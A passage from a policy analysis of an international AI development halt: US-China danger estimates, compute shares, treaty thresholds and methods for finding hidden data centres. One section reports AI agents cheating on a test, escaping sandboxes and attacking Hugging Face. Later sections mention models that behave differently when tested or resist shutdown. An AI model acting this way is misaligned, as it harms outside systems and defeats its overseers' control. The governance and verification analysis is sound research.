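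Much of that resembles what an American safety researcher might write. But TC260 also makes innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk. The framework is also non-binding guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to ongoing access to training. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China, though regulators can then examine how the company trained the model. A halt would have to cover laboratories that keep dangerous models to themselves, and these rules might not.

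This evidence doesn't show how high the Chinese government's estimate of the danger is. TC260 gives no probabilities, and its text would fit a government in any of the three ranges, since a committee can list dozens of risks and believe that good engineering will deal with every one. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable. It quotes Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". That is one well-placed person's impression, and he was talking about experts, not policymakers.

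The foreign ministry's reply to Amodei is also weak evidence that China rejects a slowdown. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Zhao points out that Guo was answering a question that included Amodei's claim about the threat from a Chinese lead, and that he took no position on any particular way of slowing down. A day later Guo was milder, saying that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and that the United Nations should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Still, he didn't say that China would stop if America did.

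### What the talks have covered

In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House published the terms on 25 September but did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Nearly two months later, the two sides still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

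Bessent described his aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China", and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". His proposals cover testing models and handling accidents, on the assumption that both countries will go on building.

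The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November didn't go much further. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents also reached their understanding on military decisions, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A government with a danger estimate of 0.05 could readily agree to all of this. Keeping a person in charge of weapons, or calling the other capital after an accident, is a much smaller concession than giving up a race, so these agreements are almost no evidence of whether either side would halt.

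### Other governments

Evidence about other governments is thin, and the best of it comes from the G20, the group of large economies. Its leaders meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), so the summit had produced nothing by the start of the month. Its ministers met in North Carolina in early September, where all the members, including China and Russia, backed an American text called the Carolina Principles, which urges governments to make flexible rules sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators. The leaders are due to adopt it formally.

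France, the UK, India, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia all belong to the G20, but the G20 text doesn't show that they all disbelieve in the danger. The host wrote it, nobody asked them about a halt, and China gave its support less than two weeks before TC260 called for vigilance over self-improving AI. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, supported innovation at the same meeting but warned of a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and wanted close international coordination, InfoCom reported. India will probably side with Washington on growth and technology while pressing the needs of developing countries, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The United Arab Emirates, which has some of the largest data-centre plans outside America and China, isn't a G20 member.

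Governments don't even agree on where to discuss the question. Xi has promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation since 2025, while the United States rejects AI regulation by international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

Someone designing a halt would learn more by asking each government whether it would stop if the United States and China had stopped and its own inspectors had confirmed this than by asking whether it is "concerned about AI safety", since all governments say that they are. A yes would suggest that fear of rivals is the obstacle, while a no would suggest that the government does not believe in the danger, or that it sees a prize large enough to take the risk anyway.

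### Did the incidents of 2026 change anyone's mind?

In July, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a test hacked their way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government portal and several American government websites, according to Veja.

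Officials in China and the United States have taken notice. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior Chinese cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. TC260 included the same behaviour in its framework two weeks later. Bessent has said the two countries need to discuss uncontrollable agents. Even Trump's shift from "won't happen" to "some bad elements" could be a small concession, though the two phrases may refer to different risks.

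Chinese regulators described loss of control in 2024, and American and Chinese delegations were discussing guardrails in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents seem to have given officials better examples of a risk they had already identified. Neither Washington nor Beijing responded by proposing a halt.

A simple calculation can help judge whether the incidents should have had a larger effect. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that engineers can keep advanced AI under control, in which case it sees no danger. It gives a 10 percent chance that present methods will fail, in which case it puts the danger at 0.5, so its overall estimate is 0.05. If an incident occurs that is three times as likely if present methods are failing, Bayes' rule raises the chance that they are failing from 10 to 25 percent. The estimate of danger rises to 0.125, which is enough to make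 the government prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. A second, independent incident that is equally strong evidence raises the estimate to 0.25, and a third raises it to 0.375, which is inside the assurance range.

The result depends on that factor of three. If officials blame a badly secured test environment, and think such a mistake equally likely whether or not AI is controllable, the factor is one and their estimate doesn't change. Several incidents with the same cause are also weaker evidence than several independent ones. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. A sceptical minister can accept every fact in his account and still decide that those two differences are decisive.

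Incidents can also make governments want powerful AI rather than a halt. When an agent breaks into a server by accident, governments can see that its owner could use it to do so deliberately. On 13 September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. This fear of a rival's tool gives Beijing a reason to want equally good models of its own.

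Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that mistakes with military AI would keep killing people until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. If the same is true of AI in general, governments that wait for proof of the danger may agree to a halt too late for it to help.

### Why a warning can look like a trick

Amodei's essay called for a slower pace, and also for keeping advanced chips away from China because he thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, another state newspaper, called similar appeals from three American AI companies a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty more mildly in the Los Angeles Times, asking what cooperation on safety would consist of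 if Washington wants it while restricting China's computing.

The suspicion is reasonable given the payoffs in the worked example. A government that is racing gains 50 − 50d if its rival stops, which is 32.5 points for the worried government and 47.5 for the unworried one. Both therefore benefit from frightening the other side, and the one that doesn't believe its own warning benefits more. This makes a warning by itself poor evidence of what the speaker thinks. Americans similarly discount Chinese interest in safety. In May, Bessent said that America's lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

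An offer to halt together and admit foreign inspectors to one's own data centres would be more convincing. If the rival accepts, a government that believes in the danger gains 42.5 points, while one that doesn't loses 2.5, so a disbeliever has some reason not to make the offer. It might still bluff if it were certain the rival would refuse. Naming sites and a starting date makes bluffing riskier, because the rival might accept.

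Neither government has publicly made such an offer. Washington's November restrictions on Chinese access to chips are not evidence that it disbelieves in the danger, because a government in a race benefits from a slower rival either way. But the restrictions will make Beijing less likely to believe the next American warning.

### What shared testing could add

Testing offers a way round this, because it could let a government see the danger in its own models instead of taking a rival's word for it. Suppose American researchers find that a new training method produces models that resist being shut down. If they share the test they used, Chinese researchers can run it on a Chinese model and report to their own ministers. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November could make this possible, even if neither side showed the other its results.

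Tests by third countries may help too. Britain's institute found the weakness in Kimi K3 without any American company vouching for the result, although Beijing may not regard a close American ally as neutral. Anyone can download and examine an open-weight model, and the leading Chinese developers have increasingly published their weights. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their leading models, so Chinese testers can't examine American systems as thoroughly as Americans can examine Chinese ones.

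Governments would have to choose the tests carefully. A test of whether a model stays inside its sandbox, or lets an operator switch it off, is directly relevant to the danger. If governments shared a test of how well a model hacks, they would also learn who is ahead, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that this can make a close race riskier.

A passing result deserves less trust than a failing one because, as TC260 itself notes, some models behave differently when they detect a test. A developer in either country could also keep its most worrying model out of the exercise, since American testing before release is voluntary and outside evaluators have no continuing right to enter a Chinese laboratory during training.

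Good tests might also lower the estimates. If years of shared work showed that developers could reliably control each new generation of models, a government could reasonably lower its estimate from 0.35 to 0.05 and lose interest in a halt. Negotiators who want a sceptical government to accept the tests have to be willing to accept that result themselves.

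## Decide how much of the world's compute must stop

Governments that agreed on the danger would next have to decide how much computing to stop. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, suggested giving the world the means to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years.

### Buterin's pause button

Buterin (2025) proposed the cut in compute in *d/acc*, in reply to people who work on AI safety. They had objected that his plan to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and computer security, would take far too long if superintelligence was only about five years away. If they were right, he would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and he would add the cut only if liability looked too weak. He wanted the ability to cut compute in place beforehand, for use if systems near superintelligence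 began to do things that risked catastrophe.

Under his scheme, manufacturers would put a small trusted chip in every industrial AI machine. The machine would keep running only if it received fresh signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine in the world, so nobody could keep one running without keeping them all running. Any one of the three bodies could therefore stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, and governments would hesitate to hand over that power.

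The button would barely affect developers until someone pressed it. An all-or-nothing switch also makes it hard to exempt militaries, which safety laws normally do and which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster. He distrusts rules based on the cost of training, because DeepSeek-V3 had just matched the best models for about $6 million. He deliberately proposes stopping less than 100 percent of compute, because going further would mean putting spy chips in consumer laptops and coercing small countries. The halt would give the world more time, and he thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

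One critic called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin replied, according to Coinlive, that nearly every plan for dealing with powerful AI is hard, but this one is less hard than other pauses. Governments would make the main decisions before the dangerous period began. A defector would then have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, while under other schemes it could secretly flip a few switches.

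That reply works only once most of the world's chips have the lock, and the chips in use today don't. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If the total kept growing at that rate and every new chip had the lock, unlocked chips would make up 10 percent of it after about two and a half years and 1 percent after nearly five. Until then, governments would have to switch off the older chips some other way. China makes its own AI chips, so its manufacturers would have to fit the lock too.

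### Who has the chips

A percentage cut also affects some owners much more than others, because a few of them own most of the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. That figure comes from Epoch AI, whose own total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100-equivalents, so it almost certainly measures computing power rather than the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A million of Google's newest TPU chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

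Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a named company and attributed 1.12 million to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million to Google. The largest American data centre operators, known as hyperscalers, are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These figures give the following rough picture for the end of 2025.

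| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 | 46% |
| Other named companies | 1.4 | 7% |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| Smaller and unknown owners | 3.4 | 17% |

Compute is not always located in its owner's country, because American companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives newer estimates of where chips end up, based on customs records. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

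China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because it relies on weaker chips, 何 writes. The market researcher IDC counted 2.0 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, but that figure also counts units rather than compute. A treaty that allotted chips by number would therefore misjudge how much compute both countries have.

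The 5.5 percent in the table leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates the total at about 2.8 million, or 14 percent of the end-2025 world stock, but gives that figure only to within a factor of ten. The larger figure is more useful for planning a halt, because a rented chip can train a forbidden model as well as an owned one.

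If the United States and China switched off every AI chip on their soil, world compute would fall by about 82 percent, which is less than the 90 percent minimum in Buterin's range. To reach 90 percent, they would also have to stop nearly half of the rest of the world's compute. American companies own some of it, and Washington could order them to switch it off, but other governments might object.

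### Why the largest pool matters more than the percentage

The same percentage cut can make a forbidden training run impossible or merely slow it by a few weeks. Suppose the halt is meant to prevent a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than 150 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and each H100-equivalent does 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the H100's peak speed. One H100-equivalent would need 14.5 million days for that run. Dividing 14.5 million by the number of H100-equivalents in a pool gives the days the pool would need.

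| Who keeps computing | H100-equivalents in each pool | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| One holdout with 10% of the world stock | 2,020,000 | 7 days |
| One holdout with 1% | 202,000 | 72 days |
| One owner | 100,000 | 145 days |
| One owner | 10,000 | 4 years |
| Fifty owners sharing 1% equally | 4,040 | Nearly 10 years |

A 99 percent cut leaves 202,000 H100-equivalents running. A single holdout with all of them would finish the run in less than three months, but if they were divided among fifty owners, each owner would still be working on it long after a two-year halt had ended.

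Cutting everyone's compute by the same percentage would not solve the problem either. If Google kept 1 percent of its 5 million H100-equivalents, it would have 50,000, enough to finish the run in about 290 days. If it kept 10 percent, it would need about a month. Both are shorter than the one to two years that Buterin hoped to gain.

These times are minimums, because a real project also uses compute for experiments and needs engineers, data, electricity and fast connections between its chips. But fifty small owners might link their chips over a network, and better algorithms could make a smaller run just as dangerous.

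The same calculation also gives the largest pool of compute that the halt can leave outside. For the run to take longer than two years, no pool can exceed about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. For a one-year halt, the limit is about 40,000. A state with only half a percent of the world's AI compute would be well above both limits.

The limit should be a number of H100-equivalents because a fixed percentage allows more compute as the world's stock grows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the compute sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of the world's stock nine months earlier. If the stock grew 2.6 times during 2026, it would be about 52 million at the end of the year, and 1 percent of it could finish the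 run in four weeks, compared with ten weeks for 1 percent of the stock at the start of the year.

Buterin's percentage does make sense for a fight against an AI system that has already escaped human control, which he also had in mind. He thinks the outcome might depend on whether the AI has ten to a hundred times less compute. Copies of a finished model can run separately, so fifty small sites can run about as many copies as one large site with the same total hardware. The halt would therefore need to reduce the total compute left running, wherever it is.

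Even then, H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure. In mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak AI compute but 73 percent of its estimated capacity for running AI agents, because they have faster memory and better links. If the 10 percent of compute that escaped a halt were all Blackwell chips, it would hold nearly 15 percent of that capacity. The capacity estimate is theoretical, and in a check on the Kimi K3 model one Blackwell version achieved only about half of what Epoch AI had predicted.

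A 90 percent cut would also be extremely disruptive. Epoch AI puts the compute running at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. The cut would leave 1.6 million for all the world's AI services, from chatbots to the systems that choose advertisements for Google and Meta. For comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably had fewer than 4 million between them.

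A halt can cover chips by monitoring them, without switching them off. The MIRI draft would monitor nearly all chips and let most keep running old models. If the goal is to prevent a new training run, this is better than shutting down 90 percent of chips and leaving the rest unmonitored, because it disrupts the public less and leaves no large pool of chips free for training. Governments could reserve the deep cut for an emergency in which a dangerous model was already loose.

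### What the treaty drafts would prohibit

How small the pools of compute outside the halt must be depends on the size of run it forbids, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, prohibit only runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and require licenses from 10<sup>25</sup>. The "pause button" proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>, and MIRI's sets it at 10<sup>24</sup>. The last column of the table below applies the earlier arithmetic to each limit.

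| Draft | Prohibited training run | Largest pool that a two-year halt could leave outside |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 40 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 400 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 40,000 |
| Aguirre | Above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 40,000 |

(MIRI's own limit of 16 H100-equivalents is lower than 40 mainly because Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run about two and a half times as fast.)

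A run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be 500 times MIRI's limit, but Miotti and Aguirre would allow it with a licence. Both also limit how fast a cluster can compute, Miotti to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s at peak speed) and Aguirre to 10<sup>20</sup> (about 100,000). A cluster at Miotti's limit would take nearly eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so his speed limit helps enforce his limit on total compute. At Aguirre's limit it would take about 290 days, so his draft relies much more on inspectors noticing what a large cluster is doing.

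Lower limits bring many more data centres under the halt. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Most of these probably do little AI work, but governments would have to verify that. MIRI's limit covers even smaller clusters.

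The better limit depends on how long the halt has to last. For one or two years, a limit near 10<sup>27</sup> has a great advantage because governments could apply it quickly to the largest sites. Over decades, the compute needed for a dangerous model could fall well below that limit, which would make the extra trouble of a low limit easier to justify. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so a government that chooses the high limit is betting that models just below it are safe.

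### How much time a partial halt buys

A halt that leaves out a capable state may still delay the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate a delay of about six months if the United States stops alone and perhaps a couple of years if China stops too. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a newer estimate of the American lead, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, that is close to the first figure, at around 6.5 months. That estimate is second-hand, and other comparisons are hard to convert into months. The best Chinese model was only 2.7 percent behind in a ranking of users' preferences in March, while American and British evaluators found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at hacking.

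American developers have about 16 times as much compute for training as Chinese developers, which by itself would imply a lead of about 13 months. The estimate falls to 6.5 months because Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. (American accusers say that Moonshot did this with American models, and China's embassy has called the charge unfounded.) If American companies stopped training but kept selling access to their models, Chinese developers could reach the present frontier by distillation, but would then have no stronger model to learn from.

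The delay from an American halt could be longer than America's lead over China. For example, American developers might be 12 months from a dangerous capability, with China 6.5 months behind them. If China keeps up its pace after America stops, it reaches that capability 6.5 months later than America would have. If China's pace halves once it catches up and has no leader to copy, it needs 6.5 months to reach the American frontier and another 24 to reach the dangerous capability, which makes the delay 18.5 months. Nobody has measured how much China's pace would fall.

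A lack of chips wouldn't delay China for long. With the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to it, China could in principle finish the 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 13 days. It would mainly need time for research, including the many experiments that come before such a run.

Scher and colleagues expect a couple of years from a joint American and Chinese halt, but much less evidence supports that estimate because there is no comparable measure of how far everyone else lags. Epoch AI's shares imply that the rest of the world had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, spread across many governments and companies, including American cloud providers. Two years seems plausible if the halt also binds those providers abroad. Otherwise, a wealthy state might rent 100,000 H100-equivalents from them and hire engineers who lost their jobs because of the halt.

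A leader can also halt for less time than its lead and still be ahead when it resumes. With a 6.5-month lead, the United States could halt for four months and still be 2.5 months ahead, but it would have to rebuild its lead before doing this again. Washington would also need to know how big its lead was, and the evidence for 6.5 months isn't good enough to rely on in a close race.

### When a partial halt is worse than none

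Delay does little good if it lets a more reckless developer build the technology first. Suppose a cautious leader would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it got the technology first, and its less cautious follower would have a 35 percent chance. If both continue, the leader has an 80 percent chance of being first, so the overall risk is 23 percent. If only the leader stops, the risk rises to 35 percent. The halt helps only if the extra time reduces the follower's risk by about a third, to below 23 percent.

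The extra time might do that. The leader's researchers could work on methods of control and publish them, though these would help only if the follower used them. A follower with no close rival also has less reason to hurry, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team far ahead of the rest can be careful without losing the race. But if two reckless developers remain, they keep racing each other and that benefit mostly disappears.

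All this assumes that the side that stops is the more cautious one. If leader and follower are equally careful, the leader's halt doesn't make the eventual winner more reckless, and any useful delay is a gain. Chinese and American officials' statements about the danger are too vague to show that either government would be more careful, but people who object that an American halt would hand superintelligence to China often assume that China would handle it worse.

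Buterin worries about this kind of selection too. He thinks whoever "cheats" most in a general slowdown gets ahead. He also thinks such restraint can't last forever, though he grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far. He rejects the plan of the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which America wins the race and then forces China to limit its machines. Buterin would limit everyone equally, because he thinks that plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power.

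A voluntary halt among a few companies is the partial halt most likely to backfire. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all stopped at the end of 2025, at least three quarters of the world's running AI compute would have kept running. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind was then using slightly under half of Google's total, or more than 2 million H100-equivalents. With that much compute, this one rival could have completed the 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about a week.

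A halt on the companies that own the chips would cover much more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers. A single American law binding the five hyperscalers would cover 71 percent of world compute, including much of what those two developers rent. It would still leave China and several wealthy states with far more than 20,000 H100-equivalents each, so the law alone would provide only months of delay.

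## Find the chips that have not been declared

A pool of 20,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two years, whether it belongs to an open holdout or to a party cheating in secret. Inspectors have to find a data centre whose existence a government denies to catch a secret cheat.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a chip-based agreement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. For each, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute below which a policy stops working. The compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall, so a policy that works now may fail later.

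They find no clear point at which monitoring of known chips would fail, because inspectors can always have the power cut. Tracking new chips also remains reliable, because so few factories make them. A secret chip factory may become feasible one day, but it would be bigger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied. Hidden data centres are the weak point, because smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings and leave inspectors with more buildings to rule out.

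The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus less on finding undeclared chips than on monitoring declared ones. Their comparison tables list no method of detecting hidden facilities in the drafts by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, though the Al Ramiah draft provides for inspections of suspect sites. If inspectors can track every new chip, they need to search for old ones only once, when the halt begins. But any chips they miss then could stay hidden for years.

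### How a search would work

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods partly by whose permission they need. A foreign government can use satellites without asking anyone, but it needs the suspected state's approval to send inspectors. A search would therefore probably begin with remote methods such as satellite imagery.

The search would start with manufacturers' sales records, which show who bought the chips. Washington can demand Nvidia's records and Beijing can demand Huawei's, so a suspected state may control some of the evidence against it. As an outside group, Epoch AI traced more than three quarters of the world's AI compute to named owners, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of it. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a government could do better. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker,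 Kulp and colleagues (2025) also propose asking the suppliers of other data-centre equipment. A ministry that obtained its chips on the black market might still have ordered its cooling equipment from an ordinary company.

Satellites can show that machinery from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates visual and infrared satellite surveillance as feasible within a year. Infrared images may reveal a building whose temperature hardly changes between day and night because its chips run constantly. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites probably can't tell an AI data centre from any other kind, and may confuse data centres with factories. Aircraft take sharper pictures and can photograph buildings from the side, but the suspected state can close its airspace to them.

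Finding a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes buying satellite images and reading permits and company statements once its researchers know that a site exists. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute.

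Inspectors can separately check electricity records for undeclared data centres, which draw a heavy load that barely varies over the day. They need the local utility's help to see this load, and in practice that usually means they need the suspected government's help. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A government can also keep a data centre's load out of the utility's records by generating its own power.

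Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite images and power records work best together, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Using both should catch a careless cheat. But a government willing to build underground would probably also install its own generators, and then both methods would fail.

Other sensors are less useful for searching. Internet monitoring can miss a training run because its heavy data traffic stays inside the building, and the owner can disconnect the site from the internet. Seismic and acoustic instruments can pick up underground construction or the vibration of cooling machinery, but somebody has to place them near the site, so they can only confirm an existing suspicion.

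Human sources can reveal things that cameras miss. A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, engineers and guards, any of whom might talk to a foreign intelligence service. This doesn't require the suspected government's permission, whereas openly interviewing its scientists does. Suppose 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. The project then has a 13 percent chance of staying secret for the year. If each person's chance is 0.1 percent, the project has an 82 percent chance of staying secret. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a secret AI project. A government can make each person less likely to expose it by screening staff and threatening leakers, and a small site needs fewer people who could talk.

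Inspectors would follow up the best leads with challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that a treaty party suspects. They need the suspected government's permission to enter, so the treaty must secure its consent beforehand. Otherwise, a cheating government could remove the chips while it argued about access. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 1,250 standard servers, which could be trucked away, although the government would then have to explain the 10 megawatts of cooling left in the empty building.

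Inspectors can't visit every possible site. At 500 sites a year, they could visit every known data centre above 10 megawatts in less than three years, even using the highest estimate in the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts would take 20 to 60 years, and that count excludes secret sites disguised as warehouses.

A cheat might also hide chips inside a data centre it has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of data centres for hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks the design of nuclear facilities. They admit that underwater data centres, and other well-hidden sites whose owners guard their secrets closely, would be hard to find with their methods.

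Their six layers of verification, which include security features on chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, mostly help once inspectors know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart's catalogue is broader and lists up to a hundred measures. Appendix D of the MIRI draft deals specifically with the initial search for existing chips, which Scher and colleagues would assign to intelligence agencies and police forces working together. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, only Scher and Thiergart's catalogue includes seismic and similar sensors, while both it and the MIRI draft would track where AI researchers work. Tracking researchers seems worth copying, since a secret project needs experts and their disappearance from public jobs could be a clue. None of these works calculates how small a facility has to be before each method fails.

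### What facilities of different sizes reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten attempt that calculation at four sizes.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Inspectors can't rule it out |
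| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling that looks too big for its building. It needs only about 2,000 square metres, and 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Cooling towers are uneconomic below 5 to 10 megawatts, so a facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents would use air-cooled chillers like those on supermarkets and offices. A facility of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

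The claim that satellites can detect data centres above 10 megawatts rests on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above that size in its sample. The sample included only four smaller sites, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and the classifier missed them all. One was a small university cluster. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

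Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large data centres the sample contained. If there were 30, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10 percent even with a perfect score. They don't report false alarms either. In a nationwide search, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million ordinary buildings would give inspectors 10,000 false leads.

They warn that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single analysis using open sources. The analysis shows that facilities of that size can be detected, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. Concealment could make even larger facilities hard to find, though they say its effects are very uncertain.

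*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary on LessWrong, says that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It adds that concealment may raise that number. For covert state defection it almost certainly would, because the government would try to hide the project. One reader made much the same objection by quoting the writers' own paper, which says that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

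Inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters under some treaty drafts than under others. Under Miotti's and Aguirre's limits, missing one facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents might be tolerable during a short halt, because the facility would need nearly eight years to complete a forbidden training run. The same facility would pass MIRI's limit in three days. Even the 100 chips in a shipping container would pass it in less than ten months, and no physical method can reliably find that container. Enforcing MIRI's limit therefore depends on sales records, informants and a thorough first count.

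### How many chips could be missing?

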